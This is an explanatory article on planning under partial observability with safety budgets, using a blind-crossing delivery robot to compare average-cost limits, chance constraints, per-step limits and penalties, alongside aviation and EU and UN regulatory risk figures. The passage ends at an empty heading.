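# Safety Budgets for Rare Failures in Planning Under Partial Observability

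## Planning with a hidden state and a limit on cost

Planning under partial observability means choosing actions one after another when sensors give only partial or noisy evidence about the true state of the world. For example, a car's sensors cannot detect what is behind a parked van, and a warehouse robot has only a rough estimate of its own position. A safety budget requires the robot or vehicle to do its job as well as it can while keeping the chance of harm, or the expected amount of harm, below a limit the designer sets in advance. That limit is usually low because the failures that worry designers most should almost never happen.

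The usual model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965 and operations researchers developed it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it to artificial intelligence, and opens with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building.

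### A robot at a blind crossing

In an invented example, a delivery robot comes to a crossing where a wall blocks its view. A person is standing behind the wall with probability 0.01. If the robot drives straight through while a person is there, it hits them half the time, so driving through has a collision risk of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The robot can also stop once to look, which takes 5 seconds. If a person is there, the robot sees them with probability 0.9, and it never sees a person who is not there. If the robot sees somebody, it waits until they have gone and then crosses safely, and the example does not count that wait as delay. If it sees nobody, it drives on. The operator allows a collision risk of at most 0.001 per crossing.

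A POMDP describes this with three sets and three functions. The sets are the states of the world (a person is behind the wall, or nobody is), the actions (drive, look, wait) and the observations (person seen, nobody seen). The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of receiving observation o after action a leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the immediate reward. At the crossing, this is minus the number of seconds lost, so it is −5 for looking and 0 for the other actions. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

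### Belief

The robot cannot see the state, so it has to act on what its past actions and observations imply about the state. The belief b summarizes this as a probability distribution over states, where b(s) is the probability of state s. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that if it is computed correctly, further detail about past actions or observations would give the robot no more information about the current state.

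After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the divisor makes the results add up to 1.

Looking does not change whether a person is at the crossing, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.01. Suppose the robot looks and sees nobody. It misses a person who is there with probability 0.1, which gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. An empty crossing always looks empty, which gives 1 × 0.99 = 0.99. The new probability of a person is therefore 0.001 ÷ 0.991, or about 0.00101. Driving on at that belief carries a risk of about 0.000505. The robot sees nobody and drives on in 99.1 percent of crossings, and in the rest it sees the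 person and waits, so the risk of the whole plan, calculated before the robot looks, is 0.0005.

Movement changes beliefs as well, so a robot can learn about its position even when its observations are identical. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, where the third is a recognisable goal and the other three look alike. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three, and each move has a one in ten chance of going the wrong way. After moving east once without reaching the goal, the robot assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 to the first, second and fourth cells. After a second move east with the same observation, the probability of the fourth cell rises to 0.736.

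If the robot simplified planning by treating the most probable state as the true one, it would always drive straight through the crossing, at five times the permitted risk. This is because "nobody there" is the most probable state both before and after it looks.

### Policies and the belief tree

A policy is a rule that maps the belief to the next action, or to a probability for each action. The standard objective is the expected discounted reward, E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. This sum also equals the expected total reward of a task that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, which is often a more natural interpretation for a machine with an uncertain working life. The crossing takes only a couple of steps and needs no discounting, so it uses γ = 1.

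One way to compare policies is to draw a belief tree, whose root is the current belief. The root has a branch for each action, each branch splits by observation, and each split leads to a new belief, where the pattern repeats. The crossing's tree is tiny. "Drive" ends the episode. "Look" leads with probability 0.009 to certainty that a person is there, and with probability 0.991 to a belief of 0.00101 that a person is there. A planner can work backwards from the ends of the tree, averaging over observations and taking the best action at each belief. But with four actions and five observations, the number of branches grows 20-fold at every step and reaches 64 million after six steps.

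Monte Carlo tree search grows only the parts of the tree that look promising. Each round begins at the root with one state drawn from the current belief. The search then moves down the tree, and after a history h it picks the action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) ÷ N(h, a)). Here Q(h, a) is the average return so far from that action, N(h) is the number of visits to the node, N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried. A simulator supplies the next state, observation and reward. When the search leaves the existing tree, it adds a node, continues the simulation to some depth with a simple rule such as random moves, and updates the averages along its path. After many rounds the robot takes the action with the best average, receives a real observation, and plans again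 from its new belief. Silver and Veness (2010) introduced POMCP, the version for hidden states, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. It needs only a simulator and no explicit table of probabilities, and they ran it on a partially observable Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states.

A belief over 10⁵⁶ states is too large to write down as a list of numbers, so planners keep particles, which are sampled states whose proportions stand in for the probabilities. Of 10,000 particles at the crossing, about 100 would contain a person. To update the set, the planner runs each particle through the simulator and keeps the ones that produce the observation the robot received. One of the planners in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) instead weights each particle by the probability of that observation. If the robot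 looks and sees nobody, about 10 of the 100 particles with a person would survive beside the 9,900 without one, and a set of only a few hundred particles might easily contain no person at all.

### Adding a cost and a budget

A planner that maximised reward alone would never look at the crossing, because looking takes 5 seconds, driving through takes none, and the reward doesn't account for collisions. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for each collision, but then somebody has to decide how many seconds a collision is worth. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2011) observe in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* that people often adjust such weights by hand until the resulting policy satisfies a domain expert.

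A constrained POMDP keeps the two things apart. It adds a cost function C(s, a), which is never negative, and a budget ĉ. The problem becomes:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | b₀ ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) | b₀ ] ≤ ĉ

Here b₀ is the belief at the start, and ĉ is 0.001 at the crossing. A collision has a cost of 1, so driving with a person present has an expected cost of 0.5, and everything else has a cost of 0. The robot can hit someone at most once per crossing, so the expected cost equals the probability of a collision. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget, such as one for collisions and one for battery charge.

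Kim and colleagues illustrate the appeal of a limit on cost with spoken dialogue systems. The designer sets a reward of −1 for every turn and a cost of 1 for every conversation that fails. A budget on the cost then guarantees a minimum success rate. Dialogue engineers already judge their systems by success rate and understand it much better than a value function.

The budget constraint limits the average cost over all possible runs from the starting belief. It sets no separate limit partway through a run, even if the robot has just observed something that suggests it is in more danger. Other formulations bound the probability of failure, the cost of the worst outcomes, or the cost of every run.

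The theory began with the easier case in which the planner sees the state. Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph on constrained Markov decision processes covers this case comprehensively for problems with countably many states. A POMDP is equivalent to a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs, but beliefs form a continuum, so those results do not apply directly. *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) gives an exact method. One motivating case was the maintenance of bridges and airframes, where inspection reveals fatigue damage only imperfectly and the maintainer wants the lowest lifetime cost with a failure probability of "no more than one in a million". The method computes two values for each candidate plan, one for the objective and one for the constraint. At each belief, it searches for the best plan among those that stay within the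 limit.

Three years later, Kim and colleagues found two faults in this method. It considers only deterministic policies, although the best policy may be randomized. It also enforces the limit on every intermediate plan, which the problem doesn't require. Their replacement works on a sample of beliefs and allows random choices. Both methods compute a whole policy in advance, so they suit fairly small problems. Later planners, including one by Jamgochian and colleagues, search from the current belief while the robot is running and can handle large or continuous spaces.

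### Why the best policy may be random

The crossing shows why deterministic policies can be suboptimal. Driving straight through every time has a risk of 0.005, which exceeds the operator's budget of 0.001. Looking every time has a risk of 0.0005, which uses only half the budget. If the robot drives straight through with probability q and looks otherwise, its risk is 0.005q + 0.0005(1 − q), which reaches 0.001 when q = 1/9.

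| Policy | Average delay | Collision risk | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive straight through | 0 s | 0.005 | 500% |
| Always look first | 5 s | 0.0005 | 50% |
| Drive straight through one time in nine, otherwise look | 4.44 s | 0.001 | 100% |

The random policy in the last row has the shortest average delay possible within the budget, because skipping a look is the only way to save time and every skipped look adds the same 0.0045 to the risk.

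An ordinary POMDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but a POMDP with a cost budget may have none (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023, *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). Choosing randomly between two policies earns a weighted average of their rewards, so without a budget it cannot beat the better of the two. With a budget, a mixture can be the best choice because the policy with the higher reward may exceed the budget if always used but not if used only some of the time.

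The planner needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that, in a fully observed problem with countably many states and M constraints, if any policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. A POMDP with finitely many actions and observations can reach only countably many beliefs from a fixed start, so the result applies there too. With a single budget, the planner needs to randomize at only one belief, between two actions. At the crossing, this is the belief of 0.01 on arrival.

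Kim and colleagues give an example in which randomizing helps because it lets the agent act sooner. An agent has one chance to claim a prize worth 1, and the attempt has a cost of 1 whether or not the prize is still there. The prize is present at the start and vanishes with probability 0.1 at each step. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 0.95, a deterministic agent cannot afford to try immediately. If it waits one step, the discounted cost falls to 0.9, but the expected discounted reward falls to 0.81. An agent that tries immediately with probability 0.95, and otherwise never tries, has an expected reward of 0.95 and an expected cost of exactly 0.95.

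Randomising is harmless in that toy problem but harder to accept at the crossing. Over a million crossings, the random policy would save about 154 hours compared with always looking, but it would hit about 1,000 people instead of 500. On one crossing in nine, the robot would take a risk known to be five times the permitted average. The optimisation allows this because once the average risk is below 0.001, reducing it further does not improve the objective. An operator who prefers the lower number of collisions should set the budget at 0.0005, which makes looking every time the only admissible policy, or should bound something other than the average.

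### What the hidden state costs

A robot that could see around the wall would drive through when the crossing was clear and wait when it was not, so it would hit nobody and lose no counted time. All the delay and risk in the table therefore come from the hidden state.

In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (October 2026) measured the loss in a larger problem. An agent starts at the left edge of a 7 by 7 grid and has to reach a goal on the far side. It earns a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe cell, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. With probability 0.3, a random direction replaces the move it chose. The agent is never told which cell it is in. After each step it receives one of five labels (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal), which is drawn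 at random with probability 0.1. The budget limits the discounted count of steps in unsafe cells to 0.692. For comparison, crossing the grid in six moves, with no move replaced at random, would earn a discounted reward of about 5.3.

When the agent can see its position, the best policy within the budget earns a reward of 4.162 and uses the full budget of 0.692. When the agent sees only the labels, the best policy that Zaccaria and colleagues found earns about 18 percent less, 3.426, at a cost of 0.684. Without the budget, the agent that sees only labels can earn 3.898, but its cost rises to 1.302, nearly twice the limit. In this grid, then, poor sensing lowers reward more than the budget does, since the agent that sees only labels earns less without the budget than the agent that sees its position earns within it. The two constrained policies also differ in their routes. From some unsafe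 cells, the agent that sees only labels tends to head for the edge of the grid, while the other uses the central corridor.

The figure of 4.162 is exact, but 3.426 is an approximation. Zaccaria and colleagues obtained 3.426 by combining two policies, one within the budget and one over it, and choosing between them at random at the start of each run, as with the coin in the crossing example. They estimated the reward and cost from 50,000 simulated runs, with a standard error of about 0.007 on the reward. Because 3.426 is the score of an actual policy, the true optimum is at least that high, apart from sampling error, so the real loss from poor sensing may be slightly under 18 percent.

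The agent behind that figure tracked a full belief over all 49 cells. The same paper also tests a learning algorithm that uses only a short window of recent observations and actions. After 10,000 iterations, policies that used only the latest label earned an average reward of 1.599 and exceeded the budget by 0.682. Policies that also used the four preceding steps, the longest window tested, earned 3.329 and still exceeded the budget by 0.237. Part of that excess may come from the test, in which each run uses a policy drawn at random from all 10,000 that the algorithm produced, including early ones from before it had learned to avoid the unsafe cells. Computation grows quickly with the length of the window, and a grid of 49 cells already has 800,000 possible windows of the longest length tested.

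## Turning a safety requirement into a cost and a number

The operator in the crossing example gave the limit as a number, 0.001 collisions per crossing. In practice, a requirement is often a sentence such as "the robot must not hit people", and the designer has to turn it into something a planner can compute.

### Naming the failure

A planner can limit an event only if its model contains that event, and a tester can check the limit only if the event is recorded during a run. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague for either purpose. At the crossing, the failure is physical contact between the robot and a person. The designer could have chosen a wider event, such as passing within half a metre of someone. Close passes happen more often than contacts, so they are easier to measure, but a limit on them also restricts passes that harm nobody. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024)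 uses a wider event for an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, where an encounter counts as a failure if the two aircraft end up within 50 metres of each other in altitude, whether or not they touch.

The cause of the harm also matters. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, separates hazards caused by malfunctions from hazards that arise while everything works as designed, such as a missed detection or fog. All the collisions in the crossing example are of the second kind. The sensor misses one person in ten even in good conditions, and an analysis of how often its parts break would not show this. The crossing model also has no state for failed brakes, so its 0.001 doesn't cover them. If the operator's limit is meant to cover every cause, the designer has to set part of it aside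 for faults and give the planner only the remainder.

### Choosing the cost

The simplest choice is a cost of 1 for any failure, as at the crossing. The expected cost then equals the probability of failure, as long as a run can incur the cost only once and no discount applies. If the robot could hit people at several steps of one run, and each contact added 1, the expected cost would be the average number of contacts per run. This is at least the probability of one or more contacts, so the budget would still limit that probability, but more tightly than the designer intended. Discounting loosens the limit. With γ = 0.95, a collision at the fiftieth step adds only 0.077 to the total, so a planner could meet the budget partly by postponing harm. A designer who wants the expected cost to equal the probability of failure should end the run at the first failure and leave the cost undiscounted.

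Costs can also depend on severity. Suppose nine in ten collisions at the crossing are bumps and the tenth causes a serious injury, and the designer assigns a cost of 1 to a bump and 100 to an injury. The average collision then costs 10.9, so the limit of 0.001 collisions per crossing becomes a budget of 0.0109. The planner could meet that budget by causing 0.0109 bumps per crossing and no injuries, which is nearly eleven times the original collision limit, or by causing 0.000109 injuries and no bumps, because the costs treat 100 bumps as equivalent to one injury. A designer who doesn't accept that exchange can set separate budgets, here 0.0009 bumps and 0.0001 injuries per crossing.

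### Counting exposure

A probability of failure means little without a statement of the activity it applies to. *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees* (Rossi, Feather and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of requirements from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. One is to return as much data as possible while keeping the probability of battery undervoltage below 0.0001, but the example doesn't state a period. A limit of 0.0001 is strict if it applies to a whole mission, but if it applies to each day of a 1,000-day mission, it allows nearly a 10 percent chance of undervoltage before the end.

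To convert a limit p per crossing into a figure for N crossings, multiply to get the expected number of collisions, N × p. The probability of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ if the crossings are independent. At 100 crossings a day, the policies from the previous section give these figures:

| Policy | Risk per crossing | Chance of a collision in a day | Expected collisions in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
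| Always drive straight through | 0.005 | 39% | 182.5 |
| Drive straight through one time in nine, otherwise look | 0.001 | 9.5% | 36.5 |
| Always look first | 0.0005 | 4.9% | 18.25 |

A limit of one in a thousand permits one collision per robot about every ten days. A fleet of 20 such robots could have 730 collisions a year and still meet the limit.

The expected numbers hold even if the crossings are not independent, but the daily probabilities depend on independence. If collisions cluster, perhaps because a dirty lens impairs detection for a whole afternoon, fewer days have a collision and some have several. N × p is still an upper limit on the probability of at least one collision, so it is safe to use for planning.

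It is usually better to start from the acceptable number of collisions per year and calculate the limit per crossing. If an operator will accept one collision per robot in ten years, or 365,000 crossings, the limit is a risk of 0.0000027 per crossing. No policy in the example can meet it, since even looking every time carries a risk of 0.0005. The designer would have to change the robot or the route. If everything else stayed the same, the sensor could miss a person only about once in 1,825 looks, instead of once in ten.

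The unit also affects which behaviour meets the limit. A limit per action allows more risk per crossing the more often the planner acts. At ten decisions a second, a five-second crossing contains 50 decisions, and a risk of 0.001 at each would add up to almost 5 percent. A limit per hour counts time spent parked as safe exposure, so a robot that is often idle could make riskier crossings and still meet it. A limit per crossing avoids both problems, but it doesn't cap the total risk, which grows with the number of deliveries. A limit per fleet-year does cap the total, but a robot's own record doesn't show how much of it the others have used. One solution is to state the requirement per fleet-year, derive a limit per crossing for the planner, and recalculate that limit whenever traffic or fleet size changes.

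### What regulators ask for

Aviation has the most developed system of such numbers. For transport aircraft, the US regulator's current guidance is advisory circular 25.1309-1B, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It sorts "failure conditions" by their effect and assigns each class a range of acceptable probabilities, averaged per flight hour. The upper ends of those ranges are:

| Class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
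|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly lower safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much lower safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

This scheme sets separate budgets, so a manufacturer cannot offset a higher rate of catastrophes by reducing discomfort. The figures are orders of magnitude, and for the two most severe classes the FAA may accept a result up to three times the stated value. The equivalent European rule, CS-25.1309 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has the same ceiling of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic conditions, according to the training company Sofema (2024).

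The ceiling comes from accident statistics. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were roughly four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s, and about a tenth of them involved aircraft systems. That made four system-related accidents per ten million hours, and the authorities set an objective of fewer than one, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes dividing this figure among about 100 assumed failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

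Dividing the safety budget among failure conditions matters at the scale of a fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, a total of 75 million hours. A single condition at its limit would be expected to occur 0.075 times, which fits the FAA's description of an event not anticipated in the life of the whole type. But 100 conditions at that limit would be expected to cause 7.5 accidents.

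These numbers cover failures of aircraft systems and leave much to judgement. Engineers have to classify each failure condition and justify their data and assumptions. The FAA treats the probabilities as guidelines, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The binding rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, and the FAA will not normally excuse such a failure because its calculated probability is low. A similar rule for the crossing would require a second safeguard, because one missed detection is enough to make the robot drive at someone. For complex software, which may be impossible to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process whose rigour depends on how severe a malfunction would be. For some evacuation equipment, it has found no way to define suitable scenarios for a probability calculation,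 so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

Aviation engineers also use a "target level of safety", an accident rate fixed in advance that an operation must not exceed. This target limits the harm from the whole operation, while the FAA's classes limit individual failure conditions. It is aviation's closest equivalent to a safety budget. Moss and colleagues note that aviation often states its requirements as limits on failure probability, and they cite a method for setting the target that Allen Busch published at the FAA's technical centre in 1985.

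The only overall figure in the EU's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles is in a footnote, which suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion for putting a system on the market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The manufacturer sets the actual criterion and may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The footnote's figure covers only deaths. The manufacturer decides how to limit injuries and how to divide the total between situations such as blind crossings and motorway merges.

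A small delivery robot probably falls outside this regulation, but its risk can still be compared with the EU's figure. Suppose the robot makes ten crossings an hour and one collision in a thousand is fatal. At 0.001 collisions per crossing, it would cause 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, 100 times the EU's figure. To match that figure, its budget would have to be 0.00001 collisions per crossing, even if crossings were its only fatal risk.

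The regulation also contains performance requirements that don't specify a probability. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation, mainly to add rules for automated valet parking, and left the indicative fatality figure in place. In a car park, where the vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h, the new rules require it to avoid all collisions with people or objects in its path, and the tests include obstructed ones. For a planner that works with probabilities, "all" means a risk budget of zero, which it can meet only if some policy has exactly zero risk. Otherwise, the designer still has to choose a small number and justify it.

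The United Nations has since adopted worldwide rules for automated driving that move away from a single number. Its vehicle-regulation forum approved them on 24 June 2026, and they will apply from January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and that it matches or exceeds a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reported. They also need an audited safety management system and must monitor their vehicles on the road. The draft technical regulation relies on a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of one fixed performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Countries that use the UN's technical regulations, including the United States, decide how much to incorporate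 into national law, as the NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sets out.

A planner needs a comparison with a human driver expressed as a number, and that number depends on which drivers are chosen. Accident statistics for all manual driving include drunk and distracted drivers, so "no worse than average" permits more harm than "no worse than a competent and careful driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is proposed UN guidance, treats the careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it.

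### A penalty or a budget

Once the failure has a cost, the designer can limit the cost with a budget or multiply it by a chosen weight and subtract it from the reward. At the crossing, let the penalty for a collision be λ seconds. Driving straight through then has an expected penalty of 0.005λ seconds. Looking first has an expected penalty of 5 + 0.0005λ seconds, which is the delay plus the smaller collision penalty. Looking first is better when 0.0045λ exceeds 5, or when λ is above about 1,111 seconds.

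The best policy under the limit of 0.001 drives straight through one time in nine. This policy is optimal for a penalised planner only if the penalty for a collision is exactly 1,111 seconds of delay, or about 18 and a half minutes. Few operators would agree to a penalty that low if asked directly. So even a designer who intends to use a budget should work out the penalty it implies, because a very low one suggests that the budget is too loose.

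Penalties are more useful than their reputation for hand-tuning suggests. Any penalty above 1,111 seconds makes the robot look every time, which satisfies the budget. Many operators would prefer this deterministic policy to the random one anyway, and a standard POMDP solver can find it. Penalties also come with a general guarantee. Suppose an exact solver, given some penalty, finds a policy with expected cost c. No policy with an expected cost of c or less can earn more reward, because such a policy would also have scored higher in the penalised problem. The solver's policy is therefore optimal for a budget of c, and a designer who tries several penalties gets optimal policies for different budgets.

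A penalty also favors reducing risk when doing so takes little time. If looking took only 0.1 seconds, the best policy within the budget of 0.001 would still skip it one time in nine. Compared with always looking, this would save about a hundredth of a second per crossing and double the collisions. With a penalty above 22 seconds per collision, the robot would look every time.

A budget keeps the risk limit fixed when the task changes, while a fixed collision penalty can let the risk rise. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 1,500 seconds and the robot always stops to look. Then a heavier load makes each stop take 10 seconds instead of 5. The break-even penalty doubles to 2,222 seconds, so the robot no longer looks, and its collision risk rises tenfold to 0.005 without anyone having decided that this was acceptable. A planner with a budget of 0.001 would accept the longer delay and stay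 within the limit.

An operator can also state a budget in a contract and later compare it with the number of collisions. A penalty of 1,500 seconds can't be checked this way until somebody works out the risk it leads to. If people stood behind the wall three times as often, looking every time would carry a risk of 0.0015, which is one and a half times the permitted risk. A planner with the budget would then find no admissible policy, which would alert the operator, while a planner with the penalty would carry on looking and driving at the higher risk.

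There are also policies that no price can select. At exactly 1,111 seconds, driving, looking and every mixture of them have the same total, so the price alone gives no reason to drive one time in nine. Deterministic policies can have the same problem. Suppose the robot could also creep forward slowly, with a delay of 4.7 seconds and a risk of 0.00095. Creeping is then the best deterministic policy within the budget of 0.001, since it is faster than looking. But it beats driving straight through only at prices above about 1,160 seconds and beats looking only at prices below about 667, so no price selects it. In large problems with many possible policies, the gaps are often smaller, and a well-chosen price may come close enough.

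A safety budget therefore suits an operator who must keep risk below a legal or contractual limit. If the operator would accept slightly more risk to save a lot of time, a budget does not specify how much extra risk they would accept for a given saving.

### Two comparisons on LightDark

Two papers from overlapping teams at Stanford University compare the approaches directly on versions of LightDark, a small navigation task. The agent moves along a line without knowing exactly where it is and has to stop near zero. Its position readings are poor where it starts and better in a lit region around position 10, so it helps to travel away from the goal first.

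Jamgochian and colleagues added a cliff at position 12 and charged a cost of 1 for each step beyond it, with a budget of 0.1. Stopping in the right place earns 100, stopping elsewhere loses 100, and each step loses 1. They compared POMCPOW, a standard tree-search planner, under a range of penalties for the cliff with CPOMCPOW, a version that adjusts the penalty during planning to meet the budget. They simulated each setting 100 times. CPOMCPOW averaged a reward of 17.1 at a cost of 0.090, which was within the budget and better than any mixture of the penalised POMCPOW results could achieve.

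That advantage must come from the limited search, which happened to work better in the constrained version, because with exact solvers a suitable mixture of penalised policies would do just as well as the constrained one, by the reasoning above. Another constrained planner in the paper, CPFT-DPW, earned 51.9 on the same task at a cost of only 0.044, so the search method made a very large difference. Jamgochian and colleagues describe their budgets as hard constraints, but they acknowledge that the underlying method satisfies them only in the limit of unlimited search.

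Moss and colleagues used a version of the task in which stopping outside the goal is the failure to be limited. In the other study it only lowers the reward, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. They trained BetaZero, a planner that combines tree search with a neural network, with penalties from 10 to 1,000 per failure. The usual penalty for the task is 100, the same size as the reward for reaching the goal. They compared it with ConstrainedZero, which drops the penalty and instead learns to predict the probability of failure and uses that prediction to restrict its choice of actions. Both planners had the same network and search settings. With a target failure probability of 0.01, ConstrainedZero failed in 1 percent of 100 runs and had an average return of 13.07, a better trade-off between failures and return than BetaZero reached at any penalty tested.

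Stating one target instead of searching through penalties is a clear practical benefit. The evidence that ConstrainedZero met the target is weaker. The one failure observed in 100 runs matches the average for a true failure rate of 0.01, but a rate of 0.05 could also produce it. For a limit like the EU's 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 runs would provide almost no evidence of compliance.

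## Choosing what to bound: the average, the chance of failure, the worst outcomes or every run

A limit of 0.001 permits very different behaviour depending on what it applies to. It can apply to the average cost of a run, the probability that a run includes a failure, the worst runs or every run. It can also apply at every step or at every belief.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach an address through an alley or along a hedge. It has a 0.005 chance of a collision (cost 1) in the alley and a 0.5 chance of a scrape (cost 0.01) along the hedge. There are no other costs, so each route has an average cost of 0.005 per run.

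### The average over all runs

The constrained POMDP limits the expected total cost:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) | b₀ ] ≤ ĉ

Under this limit, the alley and the hedge are equally acceptable. A high-cost run is allowed as long as enough low-cost runs offset it. The limit suits costs that recur over many runs and can be added up, such as energy, tyre wear or paint. It suits injuries only if the operator accepts how many scrapes count as one collision under the assigned costs.

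An average also limits how often high costs occur, though loosely. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative cost with mean m reaches c or more with probability at most m/c. With a mean of 0.005, at most 0.5 percent of runs can cost 1 or more, and at most half can cost 0.01 or more. The alley reaches the first limit and the hedge reaches the second, so the mean alone cannot give a tighter bound at either cost. For costs of 0.1 or more, the bound is 5 percent of runs, but the true share is 0.5 percent in the alley and zero along the hedge.

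When a failure costs 1 and ends the run, discounting makes the expected cost lower than the probability of failure, and much lower if failures come late. With γ = 0.95, a budget of 0.001 would permit a failure probability of 0.013 if every failure happened at step 50. In a 200-step run with the same small risk at each step, the discounted total includes only about 20 steps' worth of risk, so the budget would permit a failure in one run in a hundred instead of one in a thousand.

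Leaving the cost undiscounted avoids this. Tightening a discounted budget also works, but it rules out early risks that the operator would accept. For runs that end by step 50, a discounted budget of 0.001 × 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.000077, guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.001, but it forbids an early risk even a tenth that large.

### The chance of failure in a run

A chance constraint limits the probability that a failure happens at any time in a run:

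Pr( sₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ T | b₀, π ) ≤ Δ

Here F is the set of failure states, T is the last step and π is the policy. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for self-driving vehicles. Its F excludes every state in which the vehicle is stationary, so a collision does not count as a failure if another car hits the vehicle while it is stopped.

If F contains only collisions, the alley has a risk of 0.005 and the hedge has none. If F also contains scrapes, the hedge has a risk of 0.5. The risk therefore depends heavily on which events the designer includes in F, and every event in F counts the same, whether it causes a bruise or a death. The constraint also doesn't limit what happens after a failure, because a second collision in the same run leaves the probability unchanged. This kind of constraint suits requirements about one kind of event that should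 hardly ever happen, such as contact with a person or loss of the vehicle.

Some failures build up over a run, as when many actions together drain a battery. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, maximise the expected payoff while limiting the probability that a run's payoff falls below a threshold. They compare a policy that pays 10,000 with probability 0.01, and otherwise nothing, with one that pays 100 with probability 0.99. The averages are 100 and 99, so a planner that maximised only the average would choose the first policy, which usually earns nothing. Requiring 95 percent of runs to earn at least 100 excludes that policy. For costs, the equivalent constraint is Pr( Σₜ C(sₜ, aₜ) > c ) ≤ Δ.

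Chatterjee and colleagues show how to turn this into an ordinary chance constraint. The designer adds the step number and the running total to the state, and defines F as the set of final states with an unacceptable total. Their algorithm assumes that the agent can observe its rewards, and so always knows the running total. This assumption holds when a gauge reports battery use, but not when a robot can't tell whether it has scraped a parked car. As with a budget on the average, the best policy may have to randomise, and the best deterministic policy can be arbitrarily worse.

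### A limit at each step

A simpler form limits the risk at each step separately:

Pr( sₜ ∈ F | b₀, π ) ≤ δ for every t ≤ T

If the chance of failure at each of N steps is at most δ, then by Boole's inequality the chance of at least one failure is at most Nδ, whether or not failures at different steps are independent.

The main drawback of step limits is that they don't let a plan concentrate its risk in a few steps. Suppose a delivery takes 50 steps and the operator allows a total risk of 0.001, or 0.00002 per step if shared equally. At the blind crossing, even a robot that looks first has a risk of 0.0005, which is 25 times its share, so it is not allowed to cross. If the other 49 steps are on an empty pavement with no risk, the whole delivery uses only half the permitted total, and a chance constraint would allow it. The designer could assign a larger share to the crossing, but would need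 to know in advance at which step the robot will reach it. Equal step limits suit hazards spread evenly over time, such as the chance of a motor fault on a long patrol.

Huang and colleagues propose an intermediate form for runs of varying length, the interval risk bound:

Pr( failure by step T ) ≤ ρ₀ + δT

With δ = 0 this is a limit per task, and with ρ₀ = 0 it is a limit on the rate of failure. If ρ₀ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.00001, a 50-step delivery has a limit of 0.001, and the robot can use about half of it at a crossing at the start. A planner that recalculates its route at every step has to track the risk it has already taken, or it may use the same allowance repeatedly.

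### A limit at every belief

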